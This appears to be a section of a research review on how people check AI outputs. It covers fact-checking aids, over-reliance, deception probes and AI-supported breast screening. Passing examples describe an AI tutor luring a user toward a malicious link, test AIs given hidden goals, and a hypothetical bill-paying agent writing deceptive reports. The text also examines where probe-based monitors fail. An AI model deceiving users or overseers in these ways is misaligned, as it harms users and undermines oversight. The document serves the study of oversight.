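In the second wave of the Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues tested aids on the kind of case that a classifier defers. Their AI fact-checker produces several separate outputs, so they could choose which ones to show online workers: the web searches and their results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its ratings, and its confidence, in a form such as "low (65%)".

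The researchers ran ten versions of the task, each with a separate group of about 72 workers. One group had no aid, eight saw different selections of the parts, and one saw a "debate", two outputs with arguments for opposite ratings. Every aid came with a warning that it could mislead. The results here cover the 280 deferred sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time.

Workers without an aid were right 67.3 per cent of the time. Those who saw the search results and the selected quotations were right 73.3 per cent of the time, the only statistically significant improvement. Search results alone made little difference (68.7 per cent). The debate group was right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the unaided group, though the difference could be due to chance.

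| What workers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong labels corrected, of 111 | Right labels overturned, of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 71 | 35 |
| The same, plus reasoning and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 50 | 24 |

(The 45 per cent and the counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. The counts describe an average worker who judged all 280 sentences.)

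The quotations passed both parts of the test, but their benefit came almost entirely from workers overturning fewer right labels. The catch rate barely changed. When workers also saw the reasoning and ratings, they overturned even fewer right labels, but they corrected about 18 fewer wrong ones than workers with no aid. Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance when accuracy on wrong labels falls below its unaided level. They found it in three versions, all of which showed the AI's overall rating with its reasoning or its confidence.

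By these figures, the quotations alone are better than the fuller output when the AI is right on fewer than about 74 per cent of cases. Above that, the fuller output does more good on right labels than harm on wrong ones. This assumes that each aid's effects would be the same on easier sentences. In a later wave, the researchers varied workers' aid with the AI's confidence, but this brought no further gain.

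A quotation probably helps because a worker can read it and decide whether it supports the sentence. It may be accurate even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. A worker can accept a rating, however, without reading anything. Material to check doesn't help if there is too much of it. Workers took longest when they saw only the search results, and gained almost nothing from them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest aid, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many workers ignored it.

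Paying for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. The researchers offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided workers corrected 67 per cent of the wrong labels instead of 61, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Among workers offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and ratings still did much worse on wrong labels than those who worked unaided, so lack of effort probably does not fully explain the over-reliance.

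The case for quotations is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared nine aids with the same unaided group. Even if no aid had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ from the unaided group by as much as the quotations did.

### What practice changed

The researchers then offered the quotations to everyone who had taken part earlier, so that each sentence would get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the deferred sentences. This raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3 per cent with the first wave's unaided votes to 91.3 per cent.

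However, no unaided group worked alongside this one, and its members had more practice than the first wave's. Individually, they were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for practised workers with no aid in the following wave. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

The following wave also retested the aids. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the complete output, with ratings and confidence, lowered accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

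Practised workers may have learned to find good sources themselves, in which case the aid would help them little and its mistakes could still mislead them. Or the quotations' first success may have been partly luck. The data can't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a test on new recruits is a poor guide to what will help the same people a year later.

Even the best result left about 167 wrong labels among the 1,918 sentences. About 125 of them were confident errors, which no aid for reviewers could have prevented.

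### Suggested answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people possible answers instead of evidence. The questions included ones about long stories, graduate-level science and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them, and the researchers selected those on which its confidence was lowest. The main results cover 122 of these, and the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

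In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, partly because people adopted a suggested answer 61 per cent of the time even when the model was wrong. Their standard is stricter than the DeepMind study's, since accuracy on the model's errors did not fall. But people working alone got so few of these questions right that accuracy had little room to fall. Only 46 people took part in this condition, and when the researchers used majority votes instead of individual answers, the overall gain shrank to about four questions.

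Suggestions seemed to help most when they made checking quicker. On questions about long stories, individual accuracy rose from 35 to 54 per cent, though there were only 16 such questions. Searching a story for a possible answer is easier than reading all of it without knowing what matters. On tedious tasks, such as working through nested logical expressions, people seemed to use the suggestion to skip the work.

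In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked people for help with the rest, and combined the answers. This seemed to help with questions that needed several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 questions about deception. People working alone got nine of those right by majority vote. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could have answered all ten correctly and still missed the deception.

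### More agreement, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues tried similar aids on their 3,957 questions. Some raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. For other raters, Gemini 3 Flash split the questions into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. Raters could change its answers.

| Aid | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
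|---|---|---|
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
| Split questions (Xu and colleagues) | 43.5% → 35.8% | 19.3% → 20.5% |
| Three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | about 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Split questions (Shi and colleagues) | about 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

(Each cell compares people without and with the aid. The first two rows are for individuals and the last two for majority votes.)

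With Sonnet's suggestions, the majority vote corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors and agreed with about 190 more of its right answers. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. With Gemini's split questions, the majority vote corrected about 210 fewer errors and agreed with about 290 more right answers, so overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent. A manager who saw only that rise in accuracy would conclude that the aid had made people better reviewers, although they caught two fifths fewer of the model's errors.

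Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Without an aid, people refused 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans for a household robot. They refused 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's split questions.

When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other two suggestions was right, raters who picked one of the three usually missed the right one. Only 11 per cent picked it on a set of questions about deception, and 16 per cent on a set about which reply suited a conversation better. The suggestions appeared in random order, so raters could not simply have followed Sonnet's ranking. Perhaps the wrong answers came with more persuasive reasons, or raters found them plausible for the same reasons that Sonnet did.

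These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, only 11 people worked without an aid. The models also answered some of the factual questions using web search, which the raters' assistants did not have. On one set of these questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without them, which may be due more to poor suggestions than to a general problem with showing answers.

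Small technical faults can also distort such comparisons. On one dataset, the researchers' software discarded about a quarter of the unaided ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from the people with split questions, whose screen allowed only the right format. Before the researchers corrected this fault, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the questions on that dataset. Still, the fall in corrections was large and occurred with both aids, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

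Combining an aid with deferral can remove most of the aid's benefit without removing its harm. If a system already accepts most of the model's right answers automatically, it gains little when an aid makes people agree with those answers more often. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that used a person's answer only if the person was more confident than the model. The rule kept the model's answer on 60 to 70 per cent of questions, which removed most of the aids' benefit on questions the model got right. Sonnet's suggestions still lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on questions the model got wrong.

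### What a confidence score adds

In theory, a confidence score is what a reviewer needs to decide how much weight to give a label. If the scores are well calibrated, a "gun" label scored at 90 per cent should multiply the reviewer's odds of a gun by nine, and one scored at 60 per cent by only 1.5.

A confidence score is less useful to someone reviewing deferred cases, because the system has already used it to choose them. All the deferred sentences in the DeepMind study had scores between 0.5 and 0.62, so their ratings should have multiplied a worker's odds by at most about 1.6. A warning that the AI was close to guessing would have been nearly as informative.

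Workers did not seem to discount the ratings enough. Those who saw only the AI's overall rating and its confidence score did significantly worse on wrong labels than unaided workers, so the score did not prevent the harm. We can't conclude that the score caused it, though. Workers who saw the rating alone did not do significantly worse than unaided workers, but Jain and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two aided groups on wrong labels.

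On some tasks, a model's confidence score gives the reviewer no useful information. Xu and colleagues compared 39 ways of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence. They measured each by its AUC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. On 191 questions from eight sources, the best method reached 0.81. On 306 transcripts in which the model had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the best reached 0.52, barely better than chance. The model was right on about 77 per cent of these transcripts, but a reviewer could not have told from its confidence which answers to doubt. Recalibration can't fix this, because the scores of right and wrong answers barely differ.

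### Readings from inside the model

A model writes its own explanations and statements of confidence, so they may be mistaken or deceptive. Interpretability researchers look for evidence in the model's calculations instead. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input.

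To build a probe for deception, researchers collect statements that they know to be honest or deceptive, record the model's activations on each, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new statement with activations $h$, the probe's score is

$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probes that Shi and colleagues trained took the activations from a middle layer, at the end of the model's answer.

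A probe can pick up anything that separates its training examples. If most of the deceptive statements were about money and most of the honest ones were about the weather, a "deception" probe might respond to money rather than deception. It would still be highly accurate on similar statements.

Another method breaks the activations into many components, called features, each active on only a small share of texts. A second AI model reads passages on which a feature was strongly active and writes a short description of it, such as "hiding information from a customer". Software could then show a reviewer that this feature was active when the model wrote a particular sentence.

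The description may be inaccurate because the second model read only a sample of passages, or it may be accurate but the feature may be active for an innocent reason. For example, a feature for hiding information could also be active when a model summarises a fraud trial. Reviewers who see only the description have to trust it, but they have some chance of noticing either problem if they can also read the passages behind it.

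The DeepMind, Xu and Shi studies did not show reviewers a probe's score or a feature description, so they do not directly test whether these help. Shi and colleagues used probes only to choose between a person's answer and the model's. Xu and colleagues suggest using probes to find cases where a model is confidently wrong. That could send reviewers errors they would otherwise never see, but it would not in itself help them judge those cases.

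### What can a reviewer check when a probe flags an output?

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills and writes a report on each payment, and a probe flags reports as deceptive. The probe flags 95 per cent of deceptive reports and 1 per cent of honest ones, and one report in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 reports, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flags would be correct.

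The reviewer has to find the 95 cases of deception among the 1,094 flagged reports. The flag can't help distinguish them, because every report in the queue has one. A higher confidence score might indicate that deception is more likely, but otherwise the reviewer needs separate evidence.

Sometimes the output itself gives the reviewer something to check. If the report claims that the agent paid a supplier, bank records can settle whether it did, and the flag is only a reason to look. Xu and colleagues describe something similar in six of their deception cases. Most people working alone judged a deceptive assistant harmless, but most judged it correctly after seeing the model's suggested answers and explanations. However, six cases are very few, and a probe's score comes with no explanation.

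Checking the output works less well when every statement in it is true. The AI tutor's gardening advice may have been sound, so the reviewer would have had to notice that the conversation was leading toward a suspicious link. A bare "deceptive" flag on the whole transcript would not show where to look.

The model's written reasoning, when available, can be much stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues removed it from their transcripts because it made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. But many of those transcripts came from tests in which researchers had given the AI a hidden goal, and it had written about that goal openly. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, as Xu and colleagues note. A probe would be most valuable when both the output and the reasoning look innocent, but that is also when the reviewer has the least evidence for checking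 the probe's flag.

In that situation, the reviewer has no evidence beyond the score. Their sensitivity is therefore zero, and they can do no better than apply a fixed threshold, which software could do alone. Dismissing half of the flags at random would clear about 500 honest reports, but also about 48 of the 95 deceptive ones. Accepting every flag would treat 999 honest reports as deceptive. A human signature on either decision would give the false impression that someone had checked it.

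Developers could show the reviewer which sentences raised the probe's score and which of its training examples produced similar activations. The reviewer might then see that the probe had responded to a discussion of fraud rather than to a lie. This information would be more like the quotations in the DeepMind study than the ratings, which is a reason to try it but not evidence that it would help.

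A direct test would not need to be large. Researchers could randomly assign people to see an output alone, the output with a probe's score, or the output with the score and the passages behind it, and then measure accuracy separately on true and false flags. About 400 independent judgements of false flags in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share that reviewers catch. The DeepMind study collected about 2,600 judgements per group in its second wave. Finding suitable deceptive outputs would be harder, because a model instructed to deceive may have different activations from one that deceives without instructions.

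## What does breast screening show about sending uncertain cases to people?

Breast screening programmes have tried AI on hundreds of thousands of women, and they can often find out later which cancers they missed. Few other organisations can check for missed cases this way. Researchers have used old mammograms to simulate letting software decide the clear cases and showing people only the doubtful ones, but the large studies did not test this arrangement. In live screening, radiologists still looked at every image, and the software changed how many radiologists looked at each one or what they saw.

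### Double reading and follow-up

In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany, where the two read independently and, if either finds a mammogram suspicious, discuss it with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy. These tests usually show quite soon whether the recall was justified.

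Missed cancers take longer to discover, because nobody does further tests on the women the programme clears. Some of these women develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. These cases are called interval cancers, and they are common even with two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme detected only about 70 per cent of cancers.

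An interval cancer can occur even when the radiologist made no mistake. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some grow quickly after the screening and others do not show up on a mammogram. Radiologists can check for a mistake by looking at the earlier image again. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this for 429 women in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, and classified each image as a true negative, as having minimal signs of cancer, or as a false negative. This check is imperfect because a radiologist who knows that a cancer appeared may see signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on.

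### A simulation with real mammograms

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated deferral using German mammograms and radiologists' original decisions about them. The software scored each examination from 0 to 1. It labelled examinations below a lower threshold normal and those above an upper threshold suspicious, and nobody could overrule these labels. For scores in between, the simulation used the decision of a radiologist who had seen no AI output.

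The main test had 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software for clear cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the examinations with extreme scores, so the two together did better than either alone. The software also correctly labelled 63 per cent of all examinations normal without human help.

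The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97 per cent of the cancers in a separate set of images scored above it. The system would wrongly clear the other 3 per cent with high confidence. With the upper threshold held constant, a higher lower threshold increased the share of examinations cleared automatically from 44.5 to 73.8 per cent, but reduced the share of cancers found from 89.6 to 86.8 per cent, slightly below the share found by a radiologist working alone.

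The simulation overstates the share of cancers that radiologists and the software would detect, alone or together, because it included only cancers that the programme had found at screening. It also used a single reader as the comparison, although two readers examine each woman's mammograms in the German programme. The radiologists' decisions came from ordinary screening, not from reading only the cases that the software had referred. Cancer was about as rare among the referred examinations as in screening generally, so this kind of deferral might not make radiologists more alert by showing them cancer more often. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

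### A warning after the radiologist has decided

Eisemann and colleagues evaluated Vara's software in clinical use. Their observational study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. The software labelled about 57 per cent of examinations "normal" and 1.5 per cent highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled.

Radiologists still read every image. They could see the "normal" tags in their list of examinations, but the software did not initially show which images it had rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of those images normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could disregard a tag or reject an alert, and the consensus conference could still clear a woman after a radiologist had accepted an alert.

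With AI, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3), but this difference could be due to chance.

Much of the estimated gain depends on a statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and some used it for the images tagged "normal" and then switched to other software for the harder ones. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. They checked for remaining bias and found little, but they can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

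The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged "normal". Radiologists would have done 57 per cent fewer readings, and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. Recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images had that tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Clearing those images automatically would have spared the other 1,885 women a recall but missed the 20 cancers.

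### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in southwest Sweden. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the software's marks only after reading the image without them.

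Radiologists made the final decision and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. For the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the software's finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI gave extra human attention to the most suspicious images, which were also the most ambiguous because cancer is so rare in screening. The AI group had 338 cancers detected at screening and 3,800 examinations with a score of 10. Even if all of those cancers had scored 10, fewer than one in ten such examinations would have shown cancer. A low score was much stronger evidence that a woman was healthy than a high score was that she was ill.

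Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the results of two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
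| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The increase in detection was statistically significant, but the increase in recalls was not. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether this would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20 per cent more. They observed 12 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. This shows only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, though it may have been better. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless reported the 12 per cent as a reduction that AI had achieved.

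Some cancers would still get only one reader because the AI would not give them the top score. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers.

### Why did radiologists do better here than in experiments?

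The screening results look much better than those of the Dratsch experiment, which used a simulated AI, partly because wrong labels were far rarer. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations that it had tagged "normal". Even if they missed five such cancers for every one they found, fewer than one tag in 1,000 would have been wrong, so trusting the tags would seldom have caused harm.

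The software's most specific advice also came late, which should reduce anchoring. PRAIM's alerts appeared after the radiologist had made a judgement, and MASAI's marks after an unaided reading. MASAI's researchers did want the score to influence radiologists, hoping they would recall women more readily when cancer was more likely and less readily when it was very unlikely. That would be the same kind of shift in criterion that appeared in the Swedish reader study when half the women had cancer.

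MASAI's radiologists were experienced, too. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. They found out whether the women they recalled had cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback helped the radiologists learn to use the software, which might explain why the gain in detection was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women but 29 per cent in the whole trial.

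None of this rules out automation bias. The trials measured total results, so a large gain from cancers the software pointed out could hide a smaller loss from cancers the software caused radiologists to overlook.

PRAIM offers faint evidence of this. Radiologists who could see the "normal" tags found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations. Those who worked without AI, and so could not see the tags, found 0.23 per 1,000 among examinations that the software had also classed as normal. But the radiologists who saw the tags recalled slightly more of these women, which doesn't fit the idea that the tags made them careless. The rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned.

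### How often did radiologists correct the software?

We cannot calculate the catch rate from the trials. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI corrected 20 wrong "normal" tags. If follow-up reveals another 20 cancers that were visible on the tagged images, the catch rate was 50 per cent, but if it reveals another 180, the rate was 10 per cent.

PRAIM has much better data on cases where the software corrected radiologists. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about images they had judged normal and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12 per cent of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second radiologist might have caught some. The software is known to have corrected radiologists about ten times as often as they corrected its "normal" tags. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and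 the researchers don't yet know how many of those were right.

MASAI's radiologists were also willing to disagree with the AI, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women with the highest-risk examinations despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI sent 1,345 examinations for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other examinations, most of them quickly. The researchers take this as a sign that senior readers assessed the AI critically. The dismissals show that the readers didn't follow the AI blindly, but a quick dismissal can still be wrong.

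Interval cancers alone don't fill this gap. A woman may have one because the software and the radiologist both missed it, because the radiologist overruled a correct warning, or because nothing was visible at the time of screening. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to link each later diagnosis to the software's original label and the radiologist's decision, and re-examine the image.

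*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) came closer. The study used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of readers then arbitrated under each centre's rules, mainly where the AI and the first reader disagreed. The researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer up to 39 months later, including at the next screening.

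| | Recall proposed by the AI or first reader | Still recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| 44,879 women without cancer | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |
| 723 women with cancer, then or later | about 473 | about 356 |

The arbitrators removed about 73 per cent of the needless recalls and about 25 per cent of the correct ones. They avoided about 33 needless recalls for each cancer they missed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a delayed diagnosis is. These figures are calculated from the paper's percentages and combine the AI's proposals with the first reader's. The decisions did not affect patients.

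Warren and colleagues looked at 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had cleared. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next screening. It would be unfair to count all 93 as human mistakes, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was known. But in 24 women it had marked only the cancer. Before arbitration, the AI and first reader together had flagged about a third of the interval cancers. Afterwards only 9 per cent were still flagged, so human confirmation removed most of the chance to find these cancers earlier.

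Replacing a reader with AI also moved some work to arbitration, which is harder. Human readings fell by 46 per cent, after allowing for images that the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at one centre and 22 per cent at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40 per cent.

### Overdiagnosis, skill and other populations

Finding more cancers can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, because some would never have caused harm. This overdiagnosis is mainly a concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the additional cancers. In MASAI, they made up 23 of the 76 additional cancers, and the number of low-grade ones, which are the least likely to progress, did not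 increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the MASAI results as a sign of genuine benefit.

MASAI's AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. They might have appeared at the next screening or later, in which case AI found them early, or they might never have appeared. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, but these figures don't distinguish between the two possibilities because overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* that studies of later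 screening rounds would help to show the long-term benefits and risks.

The trials were also too short, and their radiologists too experienced, to show whether people lose skill when they work with AI. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they kept practising without AI about half the time. They would lose that practice in a programme that adopted the system permanently, and new radiologists might never have worked without it. Programmes may also face pressure to stop using human readers. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, which modelled the British programme, found that replacing both readers with AI was the most cost-effective option, although two readers plus AI gave women the largest health gain.

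It is uncertain how well the results would transfer elsewhere. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, in a programme that recalls unusually few women, and did not record ethnicity. PRAIM covered five makes of machine and many more radiologists, but only women aged 50 to 69. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the images differed from earlier ones. A clinic that copied its thresholds from elsewhere could send the wrong images to its radiologists, and might not find out until interval cancers appeared.

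## What makes human confirmation more reliable, and do laws ask for it?

Unlike a breast screening programme, a school district or benefits office seldom finds out later which errors its reviewers missed, so it has to test the reviewers. It can also change how they work, though most changes take extra time and some make reviewers less accurate when the AI's label is correct. European law requires only a few of these changes.

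### Judging before the label appears

A machine label anchors reviewers less if they have already recorded an answer. They can still change that answer after seeing the label, so the classifier's information remains available to them. Hiding the label altogether, which worked better for deferred wildlife photographs, loses that information.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to ask for it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

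In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people stick to it, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. The researchers were surprised that the extra step did not slow the radiologists down.

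This measure therefore suits ambiguous cases better than easy ones. Suppose it makes a reviewer reject 10 more of every 100 wrong labels, but also 5 more of every 100 right ones. It then improves accuracy only if the classifier is right in fewer than two thirds of cases.

Recording a reviewer's answers before and after they see the AI's label also produces data on how the label influences them. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests asking for a prior decision, where there is time, to detect automation bias. If a reviewer's first answer was right on 80 cases that the AI had labeled wrongly, and the reviewer then switched to the AI's label on 20 of them, seeing the labels turned a quarter of those correct answers into wrong ones.

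### A second reviewer

The EDPS describes two ways for a second person to check a decision. In sequential review, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, each reviewer judges the case without knowing the other's answer, so neither is anchored by it.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how the two reviewers' answers are combined. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 deferred cases have wrong labels, and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong labels and overturns 10 per cent of the right ones. Suppose now that half of the wrong labels are easy to spot and half are hard, and that each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones.

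| Who has to reject a label to overturn it | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels overturned | Net benefit | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 210 | 70 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Either of two reviewers | 261 | 133 | 128 | 2,000 |
| Both reviewers | 159 | 7 | 152 | 2,000 |
| Two of three, the third seeing only disagreements | 221 | 20 | 201 | about 2,230 |

Adding a second reviewer doubles the work and makes the result slightly worse under one rule and slightly better under another. Most of the gain comes from the third person, who reads fewer than a quarter of the cases. The figures in the table are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that reviewers make unrelated mistakes within each group.

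Giving the second person different evidence can help when reviewers would otherwise share a mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such a case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

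Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. The analyst, in effect the first reviewer, had passed on a wrong label. The standard format probably made matters worse, because the people who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, reports that some experienced officials also blame AI for putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster.

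The story rests on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was, so it's hard to judge how difficult the error was to find. One late success also doesn't show how many false reports got through. But the case suggests that a second reviewer should know which conclusions came from a machine and have the material they were based on.

### Planted cases

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch classification errors by adding deliberate ones to their queue, such as a clarinet labelled "gun" or a pistol labelled "safe". The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a technique from airport security, as a model. Airport screeners spend hours looking at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of them harmless. The technique inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one.

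Planted cases also make targets less rare. The reviewer described earlier, who has $d' = 2$ and aims to make as few errors as possible, finds only 10 of the 100 guns in 10,000 images. If the organisation adds 1,000 planted guns, about a tenth of the images contain one. The same reviewer should then find about 46 of the 100 real guns, but also raise roughly 180 false alarms instead of five. This assumes that the reviewer can't tell planted guns from real ones and tries equally hard to find both. Planting targets was also one of the remedies that helped in the search experiments that Becker and colleagues describe.

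The extra images take about 10 per cent more time in this example. Someone also has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted case. At Kenwood High School, the principal reported an alert that other staff had already cancelled, so a school that plants gun alerts needs a very dependable way of stopping them.

Making the planted cases realistic is harder. If they are all obvious blunders, a reviewer might catch 95 per cent of them but only half of the classifier's real errors. Past mistakes discovered later are probably the best material, though they leave out mistakes nobody has discovered yet. One example is the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers appeared between screenings.

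Planted failures are also useful in training. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's mistakes, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

### Limits on volume and session length

The evidence that attention fades is stronger than the evidence for any particular limit. Bainbridge's half-hour figure applies to watching a display, not to answering questions about cases. The decline in Anthropic's test of permission prompts may partly reflect differences between the testers.

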